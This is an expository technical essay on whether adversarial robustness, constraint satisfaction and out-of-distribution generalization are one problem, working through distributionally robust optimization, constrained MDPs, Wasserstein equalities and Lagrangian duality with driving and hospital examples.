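# Are robustness, constraint satisfaction and out-of-distribution generalization one problem or three?

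## The three properties and what it would mean for them to be one problem

Machine-learning systems need robustness, constraint satisfaction and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization if people are to rely on them. Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change within a stated set. Adversarial robustness means doing so under the worst change in the set, as if an opponent had picked it. Constraint satisfaction means keeping a measured quantity, such as harm or cost, within a fixed limit while pursuing an objective. OOD generalization means performing well on data from a different distribution than the training data. The formulas for the three are closely similar, and some theorems translate one into another. If they were one problem, solving any of them would solve all three. That would affect how researchers divide up work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI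 systems act as their designers intend.

A self-driving car needs all three properties at once. Suppose it is driving in a city where its developers gathered no data, on a street with a speed limit, toward a stop sign that a vandal has put stickers on.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers tested adversarial robustness by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label they intended on every laboratory image and on 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), that label was a speed limit sign. The 2019 paper also cites a follow-up in which the same attack failed against the best detectors of the time.

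The unfamiliar city tests OOD generalization. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) evaluates SparseDrive, a driving model trained only on data from Boston, in three districts of Singapore. The model's collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore, and the average error of its planned path rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the same pattern in other planners moved to a new city without adaptation.

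The speed limit is a constraint. Driving faster shortens the trip, and the limit caps the speed however much time the car would save.

A real incident can involve more than one of the properties. Waymo, a robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after some of them drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The cars broke a traffic rule in conditions that are probably rare in ordinary driving data. Waymo's cars now drive in 15 US cities and keep meeting situations for which they have no script, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

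### Risk and its worst cases

The formulas start from risk, the average loss of a predictor over a distribution of data:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $P$ is the distribution that produces inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so developers minimize the average loss on a finite training sample, called the empirical risk. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the generalization gap as the difference between the risk and the empirical risk. Ordinary learning theory bounds this gap assuming that training data and test data come from the same $P$.

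Adversarial robustness replaces the loss on each input with the worst loss near it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, write $\mathcal{U}(x)$ for the set of inputs that an adversary may substitute for $x$. In the notation above, the robust risk is

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)} \ell(f(z),y)\Big]$$

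A common choice for $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Suppose a classifier reads 95 of 100 signs correctly, but for 40 of those 95 some allowed change makes the answer wrong. Its ordinary risk is 5% and its robust risk is 45%. Taking the maximum over allowed changes, instead of picking one at random, makes a great difference in practice. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks withstand random noise of very large variance, yet a tiny, carefully chosen perturbation changes the prediction for virtually any input.

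Adversarial training is the standard way to lower the robust risk. For each training example, the algorithm searches $\mathcal{U}(x)$ for the perturbation that most increases the loss, then trains the network on that perturbed example instead of the original. In the driving case, it would look for the sticker pattern that most increases the current network's loss and train on the resulting image with the label "stop". The search is approximate, both in training and in evaluation. A stronger attack may succeed where another fails, so the error rate under a particular attack is only a lower bound on the robust risk.

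For OOD generalization the predictor learns from $P$ and faces some other distribution $Q$, so the quantity of interest is $R_Q(f)$. Since developers seldom know $Q$ in advance, they often ask for a low risk on the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_f\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; R_Q(f)$$

This is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, pose the problem of unseen domains in almost the same form, with a maximum over all domains, of which the learner sees only a few. If every domain is a mixture of the training domains, their problem becomes an instance of DRO. They also note that generalizing to arbitrary domains is impossible. An arbitrary new distribution could reverse every label, so any positive result needs an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

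Much depends on which part of the distribution changes. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ factors into $P(x)$, which governs how often each input occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$, which relates the input to the correct label. Covariate shift changes only $P(x)$. Robey and colleagues give the example of tissue images from different hospitals, where lighting and stain colours vary but the presence of a tumour does not depend on them. Concept shift changes $P(y\mid x)$. Their example is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with colours that depend on the label in a way that varies between domains. Colour is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. A classifier that relies on colour can do well in training and fail when the relationship between colour and label changes.

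The sets $\mathcal{U}(x)$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ are both uncertainty sets. An uncertainty set contains the perturbations, distributions or dynamics that a guarantee has to cover. For a self-driving car, it might contain every level of road friction from dry asphalt to ice. Enlarging the set makes the guarantee stronger but harder to achieve, and the guarantee does not cover anything outside the set. A classifier proven to tolerate small pixel changes may still misread a sign in fog. The adversarial risk and the distributional risk are equal when the uncertainty set over inputs exactly matches the one over distributions, which is true only for some choices of sets.

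### An objective with a limit

Constraint satisfaction adds a second quantity. In its general form, a developer minimizes the risk $R_P(f)$ subject to $C(f) \le d$, where $C$ measures the harm or cost and $d$ is the limit. For agents that make a sequence of decisions, the usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as an ordinary decision process, with states $s$, actions $a$ and rewards $r$, to which the modeller adds costs $c$. With a single cost, the task is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

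$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later steps get less weight. For the car, $r$ could reward progress toward the destination, and $c$ could equal 1 for every second the car is above the speed limit.

The limit applies to an expectation. Without discounting, a car that obeys the speed limit on nine trips and speeds for ten seconds on the tenth has an average cost of one second per trip, which satisfies a limit of $d = 1$. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance from the nearest vehicle. Either way, the CMDP assumes one fixed set of dynamics, so a policy that satisfies its constraint on dry roads can still break it on ice.

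Many algorithms solve a CMDP by turning the limit on cost into a penalty. They train the agent on the reward minus $\lambda c$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of cost. They raise $\lambda$ when the cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the cost is below the limit. These algorithms choose the policy to maximize an expression and $\lambda$ to minimize it, so the problem takes a min-max form, like adversarial training and DRO.

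### Three senses of "one problem"

Three different claims can hide behind the statement that these are one problem.

The three properties could be one problem in the sense that a formal reduction exists, meaning a translation of one problem into another such that solving the second solves the first. Reductions are common in machine learning. *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) gives the example of classification, where developers replace the all-or-nothing loss with a smoother convex one, which turns the task into convex optimization. Montasser and colleagues reduce robust learning to ordinary learning. Their procedure adds every allowed perturbation to the training set, calls an ordinary learner repeatedly with more weight on the examples that earlier predictors got wrong, and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors. The number of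 calls grows at most with roughly the square of the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example, and they prove that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable. A reduction has a direction, and this one bounds the difficulty of robust learning by that of ordinary learning plus the work of translation.

A weaker claim is that the problems share a mathematical template. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, bring adversarial robustness, domain generalization and dataset bias under a single definition of distribution shift. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers adversarial images, unseen domains and jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to produce content it should refuse) in one thesis. A common template lets researchers reuse notation and techniques, but it does not make the problems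 equivalent. Kushwaha and colleagues make this distinction for reinforcement learning, where robust and safe methods both use min-max optimization, but robust methods deal with uncertainty and safe methods with explicit constraints. In adversarial training, the maximum is taken over things that might happen to the input, whereas in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) it is taken over a penalty weight that serves to enforce a limit and does not represent a real opponent.

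The third claim is about transfer, meaning that a method designed for one property also improves another. This claim matters most to someone with a training budget, and it is an empirical claim that a shared template does not settle. Li and colleagues put their three research lines under one definition, but report that a method for one kind of shifted data sometimes helps with the others and sometimes makes them worse. Transfer also does not show that a reduction exists, since one change can help with separate problems. A sharper camera, bought to help a car read defaced signs, would probably also help it in Singapore.

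A reduction may fail to produce transfer because it can preserve the optimum, the best possible solution, but lose something else that people need in practice.

Even when an exact solution to one problem gives an exact solution to another, a guarantee about approximate solutions may not carry over. In graph theory, for example, a vertex cover is a set of points in a network that touches every link, and an independent set is a set of points with no links among them. The points outside a smallest cover form a largest independent set, so an exact solution to either problem solves the other. A simple algorithm always finds a cover at most twice the smallest size. But if 100 points are joined in 50 separate pairs, the smallest cover has 50 points and the algorithm returns all 100. That cover meets the guarantee, but it leaves no points for the independent set, even though the largest possible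 one has 50. Trained networks are nearly always approximate solutions, so an equivalence between exact optima may guarantee very little about them.

Replacing constraints with fixed rewards can also leave a learning algorithm with no way to identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task, with a third of the time spent in each place. Suppose a developer instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward for each step in either region. If the region reward is below 1, the agent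 maximizes its total by returning to the base every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If it is above 1, the agent does best by staying in one region for good. If it is exactly 1, every policy gets the same total, so maximizing reward doesn't identify the right one. If the two regions have different rewards, the agent neglects the one with the lower reward.

Yet the duality gap, the difference between the optimum of the constrained problem and that of the version that replaces constraints with weighted penalties, is zero here. The penalty version therefore has the right optimal value, but solving it still fails to produce the policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues fix this by letting the penalty weights keep changing while the agent operates, and prove that its behaviour over time then meets the constraints and comes close to the best reward.

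Robustness may also require more data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that a broad family of problems that are learnable in the ordinary sense are also robustly learnable, but the number of examples their method needs is sometimes exponential in the standard measure of a problem's complexity. They also cite a case with two bell-shaped clouds of data in $d$ dimensions, where ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples but robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. In experiments on image data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), robust training took significantly more samples to reach any given accuracy. The extra data can be unlabeled, though. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More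 Unlabeled Data*, split the robust risk into the accuracy of predictions and their stability under perturbation, and only the accuracy part requires labels.

Even a reduction with a full guarantee may rest on assumptions that are hard to meet. The procedure for turning an ordinary learner into a robust one uses boosting, which retrains the learner on examples that earlier predictors got wrong. The guarantee requires the base learner to beat chance, but *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015) warns that boosting may generate distributions too hard for it to do so. Montasser and colleagues also cite a problem that can be learned efficiently in the ordinary way but, under plausible assumptions, is computationally intractable to learn robustly.

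### What proofs, comparisons and experiments can establish

A formal reduction requires a proof, which covers every case that meets its assumptions. A single counterexample, even a contrived one, can refute a general claim. Neither shows how often real tasks resemble the case in the theorem. For instance, Robey and colleagues prove their main results for covariate shift, where the relation between image and diagnosis is the same in every hospital. Whether this is true of actual hospitals is a medical question.

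Researchers can compare existing models to see whether those that resist attacks also do well on new distributions. These comparisons can include many systems that people use, and they show whether two properties tend to occur together. But existing models differ in size, architecture and training data, so a correlation may come from any of these. For example, a larger training set could raise both scores even if the two properties were unrelated.

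Experimenters can measure transfer directly by changing the training method, holding the rest fixed and measuring a property that the method did not target. The result applies to the models, attacks and shifts tested, and it is less informative when several things change at once. The Boston and Singapore test changed the road layout, the scenery and the side of the road people drive on, so it shows that performance dropped but not which change caused the drop.

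The choice of measure matters as much. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained driving agents in one simulated town and tested them in four others. Its method completed 5.8% of its tasks in the new towns, compared with 14.3% and 6.8% for two rival methods, but its average collision speed was 4.93 km/h, against about 11 km/h for both rivals. It therefore generalized worst of the three by task success but best by collision severity. A car that makes little progress may also hit things more slowly, so distinguishing safer driving from hesitancy would require comparing the methods at equal progress.

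## Proofs that adversarial robustness is a kind of distribution shift

An attacker who slightly alters every input also changes the model's input distribution, so one can state adversarial robustness as a problem of distribution shift. For one measure of distance between distributions, the average loss under the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ exactly equals the worst risk over all distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original.

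### The equality and its proof

The distance in question is the infinity-Wasserstein distance. Think of a distribution $P$ as a heap of sand that someone has to carry, grain by grain, into the shape of another distribution $Q$. Mathematicians call a plan for doing this a coupling. It is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(z,z')$ in which the starting point $z$ has distribution $P$ and the end point $z'$ has distribution $Q$. Every plan has a longest trip, and the distance is the length of the longest trip under the plan that keeps it as short as possible:

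$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\; d(z,z')$$

Here $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all couplings, and "ess sup" means the largest distance, ignoring pairs $(z,z')$ with total probability zero. Each point $z=(x,y)$ consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The attacker may change inputs but not labels, so $d(z,z')$ is the distance between $x$ and $x'$ when the labels agree and infinite when they differ.

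Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, state the equality as a lemma:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]\;=\;\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} R_Q(f)$$

The left side is the robust risk, where the allowed changes form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The right side is the quantity that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes.

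To see that the right side is at least as large as the left, let the attacker pick the worst allowed input $x^*$ for each example $(x,y)$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the resulting pairs $(x^*,y)$. The attack is a plan for turning $P$ into $Q$ that moves no example further than $\varepsilon$, so $Q$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$. The left side is the risk under this $Q$, and the right side is the largest risk under any distribution within that distance.

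For the other direction, take any $Q$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$, and suppose some transport plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any example farther than $\varepsilon$. The plan moved each example $(x',y)$ in $Q$ from some $(x,y)$ with $x$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, so the loss at $(x',y)$ is at most the largest loss in the ball around $x$. Averaging over the plan shows that $R_Q(f)$ is at most the left side. This holds for every such $Q$, so the worst-case risk over them is also at most the left side.

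That argument assumed that a plan with no trip longer than $\varepsilon$ exists. The distance is an infimum, so it only guarantees, for every $n$, a plan with no trip longer than $\varepsilon+1/n$. Khim and Loh take a limit of the displacements in these plans, but a bounded sequence of random variables, such as independent fair coin tosses, may have no subsequence that converges in probability. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, take a limit of the plans instead. All the plans share the same two end distributions, so a single compact set holds nearly all the probability of every plan. Prokhorov's theorem then gives a subsequence that converges to a plan with no trip longer than $\varepsilon$.

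Khim and Loh require a loss that is continuous in the input or takes finitely many values, so that a worst input exists. The usual neural network losses meet at least one of these conditions. The equality also holds for every predictor $f$, not just the best one. An approximate solution to one problem is therefore an equally good approximate solution to the other, which was not true of vertex covers and independent sets.

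In a small example, four equally likely inputs, $-2$, $-0.4$, $0.4$ and $2$, are labeled by their sign, and a classifier predicts "positive" for inputs of 0 or more. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, an attacker can cause two errors by moving $-0.4$ to $0.1$ and $0.4$ to $-0.1$, but cannot move $-2$ or $2$ across the threshold, so the robust risk is 0.5. The shifted distribution, with points at $-2$, $0.1$, $-0.1$ and $2$ and the original labels, is at distance 0.5 from the original distribution and also gives an error of 0.5. No distribution within that distance gives a larger error, because another error would require moving a point by at least 2.

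### Limiting the average movement

Most work on Wasserstein DRO limits an average of the movements instead of the longest one. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

When $p=1$, this is the average length of a trip. An average never exceeds a maximum, so every distribution within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ is also within $W_p$ distance $\varepsilon$. The set for finite $p$ is larger, and Khim and Loh conclude that robustness over it is stricter.

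In the four-point example, an attacker with an average budget of 0.5 can move some inputs less than 0.5 and others more. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that the best attack solves a fractional knapsack problem. It turns the inputs nearest the threshold into errors first, then the next nearest, until the budget runs out. Half the probability is at distance 0.4, so moving it uses up $0.5\times0.4=0.2$. The remaining 0.3 is enough to move a further $0.3/2=0.15$ of the probability over a distance of 2, so the worst-case error is $0.5+0.15=0.65$. The attacker can get arbitrarily close to this value but not reach it, because a positive input has to move slightly past 0 before the classifier gets it wrong. If the budget instead limits the root mean square of the movements ($p=2$), the worst-case error is about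 0.54, and it falls toward 0.5 as $p$ grows.

The stricter requirement can also favour a different classifier. On the same four points with $\varepsilon=0.05$, thresholds at 0 and at 0.2 both have a robust risk of zero, so adversarial robustness does not distinguish them. Under a 1-Wasserstein budget of 0.05, the worst-case error is 12.5% for the threshold at 0 and 25% for the one at 0.2. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove more generally that, for finite data and a small enough budget, 1-Wasserstein DRO selects the classifiers with the largest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. A guarantee under $W_1$ therefore implies one against attacks of the same size, but the converse fails. Khim and Loh add that, for linear classifiers, the $W_1$ guarantee is unnecessarily conservative when a good robust classifier exists.

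### Rival definitions and the game against an attacker

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares several definitions of "adversarial risk" and finds that some theoretical work contains incorrect proofs because it left unclear which attackers and classifiers it allowed, or ignored whether the risk was well defined. The first definition averages the worst loss in each ball, as above. In the second, the attacker follows a fixed rule that maps each input to one altered input. The third allows a randomized rule, and the fourth lets the attacker choose any distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball. The average in the first definition can be undefined, because the worst loss in a ball can be too irregular a function of the input. Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space this never happens if the loss itself is measurable, and that the first and fourth definitions then agree.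 All four agree if the loss is also upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps downward in the limit.

Under a fifth definition, for classification, an input is vulnerable if its distance from the region of wrong answers is at most $\varepsilon$. This definition can give a different risk from the others. Suppose that every input is at $-0.5$ with a negative label, that the classifier predicts "positive" strictly above 0, and that $\varepsilon=0.5$. The distance to the wrong region is 0.5, so the fifth definition gives a risk of 1. But the attacker can move an input only as far as 0, where the answer is still right, so the other definitions give a risk of 0. Pydi and Jog prove that the definitions agree when both classes have probability densities, because such borderline inputs then have probability zero.

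Their other results concern the lowest robust risk that any classifier can achieve. If two inputs of different classes are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where no classifier can tell them apart. For two equally common classes with input distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$, the lowest achievable risk is

$$\min_f R_\varepsilon(f)=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big]$$

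$D_\varepsilon$ is the share of probability left unmatched when the two classes are paired so that as much as possible is matched within a distance of $2\varepsilon$. In the four-point example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, $-0.4$ and $0.4$ are close enough to match but $-2$ and $2$ are not, so $D_\varepsilon=0.5$ and the optimum is 0.25. A threshold at $-1$ achieves this optimum. It misclassifies $-0.4$ but classifies the other three inputs correctly under every allowed perturbation. Its ordinary error is also 0.25, whereas the threshold at 0 made no ordinary errors.

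Pydi and Jog then treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other, the attacker, chooses a shifted distribution for each class within distance $\varepsilon$. They prove that the order of play makes no difference in this game, although going second is generally an advantage because a player can respond to the opponent's choice. They also prove that in Euclidean space the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. In the example, the attacker moves $-0.4$ and $0.4$ to 0, and the classifier uses the threshold at $-1$.

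This result reduces finding the best robust risk to ordinary learning on a single shifted distribution, because the best robust risk equals the best ordinary error on the attacker's equilibrium distribution. But someone who knew that distribution and trained a classifier to minimum error on it could still end up with one that isn't robust. On the points $-2$, $0$, $0$ and $2$, the original threshold at 0 also has the minimum error of 0.25, because it gets one of the two inputs at 0 wrong whatever it predicts there, but its robust risk is 0.5.

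The game theorem is also narrower than the equality. It applies to two classes and the all-or-nothing loss, and it assumes the classifier can use any decision region, whereas a network can represent only some regions. For models with parameters, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about a related game, but only when the loss is convex in the parameters, which is not true of deep networks. The existence of an equilibrium also depends on how the attacker is limited. Pydi and Jog cite earlier work in which the attacker is penalized for movement instead of facing a fixed limit, and that game has no Nash equilibrium.

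### Domains and their mixtures

In domain generalization, data come from distinct sources, such as hospitals, and the aim is the lowest possible risk in the worst domain, seen or unseen. The learner has data from only a few training domains $P_1,\dots,P_k$, so it cannot compute that worst risk. It can if every test domain is a mixture $Q=\sum_i q_iP_i$ of the training domains, with weights $q_i\ge0$ that sum to 1. Risk is an average, so the risk on a mixture is the same mixture of the risks:

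$$\max_{q}\;R_{\sum_i q_iP_i}(f)=\max_q\sum_i q_i R_{P_i}(f)=\max_i R_{P_i}(f)$$

A weighted average of the domain risks is largest when all the weight is on the worst domain. Minimizing the worst case over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to minimizing the largest of $k$ risks, which researchers call group DRO. Suppose one model has error rates of 2%, 4% and 12% at three equally large hospitals and another has 7%, 7% and 8%. Ordinary training on the pooled data favors the first, because its average error is 6% rather than 7.3%. Group DRO favors the second, because its error cannot exceed 8% on any mix of patients from the three hospitals. This guarantee does not cover a fourth hospital with a new stain, because that hospital is not a mixture of the first three. Robey and colleagues handle such domains by assuming a model of how domains vary.

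Group DRO and adversarial robustness are both instances of DRO, but neither uncertainty set contains the other. Group DRO considers mixtures of existing groups, which change how often inputs occur but never create new ones, so it cannot produce an image with slightly altered pixels. Adversarial robustness uses a $W_\infty$ ball, which can exclude even a mild change in the mix. Suppose the share of night-time photographs in a driving dataset rises from 10% to 11%. Some daytime photographs must then be turned into night-time ones, and the $W_\infty$ distance is set by the photograph that has to change most, however few change. The shift therefore lies outside every small $W_\infty$ ball. A model can be fully robust to small perturbations and still get worse when the mix of cases changes, or the reverse. Researchers can bring the two problems closer by treating several kinds of attack as separate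 domains.

### Guarantees for shifted data

The equality makes adversarial training a defence against at least one real kind of distribution shift. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who slightly perturbs the training inputs but leaves their labels correct, aiming to make the resulting model fail on clean data. The clean distribution $P$ is then within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the perturbed distribution $\hat P$, so by the equality the robust risk on $\hat P$ is at least as large as the ordinary risk on $P$. Lowering the robust risk by adversarial training therefore lowers an upper bound on the ordinary risk. The guarantee holds only if the defender assumes a perturbation budget at least as large as the attacker's, and the bound becomes loose if the assumed budget is too large.

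Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with data that have one strong feature, centred on $1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, and many weak features, centred on $\eta$ or $-\eta$. The attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$, which reverses its relation to the label. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta=0.01$ and noise of standard deviation 1, the best classifier for the clean data is right about 92% of the time. The best classifier for the perturbed data is right only 50% of the time on clean data, although no feature moved by more than 0.02. The best linear classifier under adversarial training is right 84% of the time. It recovers most of the lost accuracy, but not all, because it ignores the weak features.

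The bound that Liu and colleagues prove covers attacks and other shifts together, and also allows for the fact that the learner sees a finite sample instead of $P$. Their uncertainty set starts from the empirical distribution $P_n$ of $n$ training examples. It contains every distribution that one can reach by moving the data a $p$-Wasserstein distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and then changing the probabilities by at most $\gamma$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(\theta,P_n)$ be the worst risk over this set for a model with parameters $\theta$. For any $\sigma>0$,

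$$\Pr\Big[\forall\theta:\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max_{d(z,z')\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,z')\big]\le\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon+\sigma,\gamma}(\theta,P_n)\Big]\;\ge\;1-e^{-n\gamma}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\delta)}$$

Here $\delta$ shrinks with $\sigma$, and $m(\delta)$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the space of possible data. In words, the robust risk on new data is very probably below the worst-case training loss, provided training allows slightly larger movements than the test does.

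A second theorem gives the same bound for the ordinary risk on any test distribution reachable from $P$ without moving any probability further than $\varepsilon$. These distributions form the $W_\infty$ ball, and the robust risk in the first theorem is already the worst risk over that ball. Liu and colleagues present the second theorem as a guarantee for corrupted images and domain generalization, but it covers natural shifts only if they are no larger than the attacks. In the experiments $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range, and fog or a different camera can easily change an image by more.

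The sample size is a further obstacle. With the default $\gamma=0.1$ and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the right side of the bound is positive only if fewer than about 3,600 balls cover the space of images. Liu and colleagues argue that covering numbers stay manageable because such images vary in only about 26 independent ways, but covering a 26-dimensional cube with cubes half as wide takes $2^{26}$ of them, about 67 million. The theorem is therefore best read as applying to enormous samples. In practice, their CIFAR-10 model withstood attacks on 48.6% of test images at the end of training, compared with 45.2% for standard adversarial training, though its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 83.3% compared with 84.8%. The experiments did not test new domains.

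### What the equality assumes

Both sides of the equality depend on a distance and a radius that someone has fixed in advance. A developer who does not know which shifts to expect cannot write down either side, and translating one into the other does not provide that knowledge.

The guarantee is also useful only if the movements are small. In ColoredMNIST, a set of digit images whose colours are linked to their labels, turning a red digit green changes some pixel values by their entire range. If distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel value, a ball large enough to include that change also includes every other image. A classifier that has to withstand every change in that ball can do no better than give every image the same label. A useful set of allowed changes would include changes of colour but not changes of shape, and no single radius can separate the two.

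Another difference between large natural shifts and attacks is that a design choice that helps with one can hurt with the other, even though both problems fit the same worst-case formula. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a regression model with far more parameters than training examples. The shift can be as large as the input but is independent of it, as when a model that predicts weight from height is used in a country where men are taller. An attacker, by contrast, looks at each input before choosing a small change to it. The paper proves that adding parameters reduces the loss under the natural shift, whereas earlier work it cites found that adding parameters makes similar models more vulnerable to attack.

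Finally, every example keeps its label when it moves. Tao and colleagues ensure this by assigning infinite cost to a change of label, and they state the underlying assumption that a small perturbation doesn't change the correct label. The four-point example breaks that assumption. Its labels follow the sign of the input, so an input that moves from $0.4$ to $-0.1$ should become negative. A classifier that calls it negative is right, but the robust risk counts this as an error. Pydi and Jog note that other definitions compare the prediction with the correct label at the new position, and under those a perfect classifier has zero risk. The equality with distribution shift holds for the definition that keeps the old label, so it is informative about real errors only where the perturbations are too small to change the correct label.

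## Proofs that connect constraints to robustness and generalization

Worst-case problems can be rewritten as constrained problems, and vice versa. Minimizing the largest of several losses is the same as minimizing a limit that all of them must stay under. Enforcing a limit is the same as playing a game against an opponent who penalizes violations. These rewritings apply to almost any problem. With further assumptions, researchers have used them to prove that generalizing to new domains is a constrained problem, and that a solution that satisfies a sample of constraints will satisfy most new constraints.

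### The two general rewritings

Let $u$ range over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and let $L(f,u)$ be the loss of predictor $f$ under $u$. Then

$$\min_f\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}} L(f,u)\;=\;\min_{f,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(f,u)\le t\ \text{ for every } u\in\mathcal{U}$$

For a fixed $f$, the smallest $t$ that satisfies every constraint is the largest loss, so the same predictor minimizes both sides. In the group DRO example, the smallest $t$ is $12\%$ for the model with the lower average error and $8\%$ for the other. This step is routine in optimization. Campi and Garatti (2007), who work on controller design, replace any convex cost with a single variable $q$ and add the constraint that the cost is at most $q$.

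To go from a constraint to a worst case, suppose the task is to minimize $F(\theta)$ subject to $g(\theta)\le0$, where $g$ is the amount by which $\theta$ exceeds the limit. The Lagrangian adds a price $\lambda$ per unit of excess, and the constrained problem becomes a game:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\big[F(\theta)+\lambda\,g(\theta)\big]$$

If $\theta$ breaks the limit, the opponent can raise the multiplier on $g(\theta)$ without bound and make the total infinite. If $\theta$ respects the limit, $g(\theta)$ is zero or negative, so the opponent's best multiplier is zero and only $F(\theta)$ remains. So for any $F$ and $g$, the first player picks the $\theta$ with the lowest $F$ among those that respect the limit.

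Training is easier in the opposite order, where the opponent first sets the penalty weight on constraint violations and the learner then responds, because the learner's problem is then unconstrained. The value of this dual problem is never higher than that of the constrained problem, and the two are equal when strong duality holds.

An example in *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) reduces to minimizing the loss $(\theta-1)^2$ subject to $\theta\le0$. The solution is $\theta=0$, with a loss of 1. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the constraint, $(\theta-1)^2+\lambda\theta$ is smallest at $\theta=1-\lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda-\lambda^2/4$. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives $\theta=0.5$, which violates the constraint, while $\lambda=3$ gives $\theta=-0.5$, which satisfies it with a larger loss than necessary. The value $\lambda-\lambda^2/4$ is largest at $\lambda=2$, where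 $\theta=0$. It equals 1 there, the same as the constrained minimum, so strong duality holds. This multiplier also estimates how much the minimum loss falls when the constraint is relaxed. Changing the constraint to $\theta\le0.1$ lowers the loss from 1 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19, close to the predicted $2\times0.1=0.2$.

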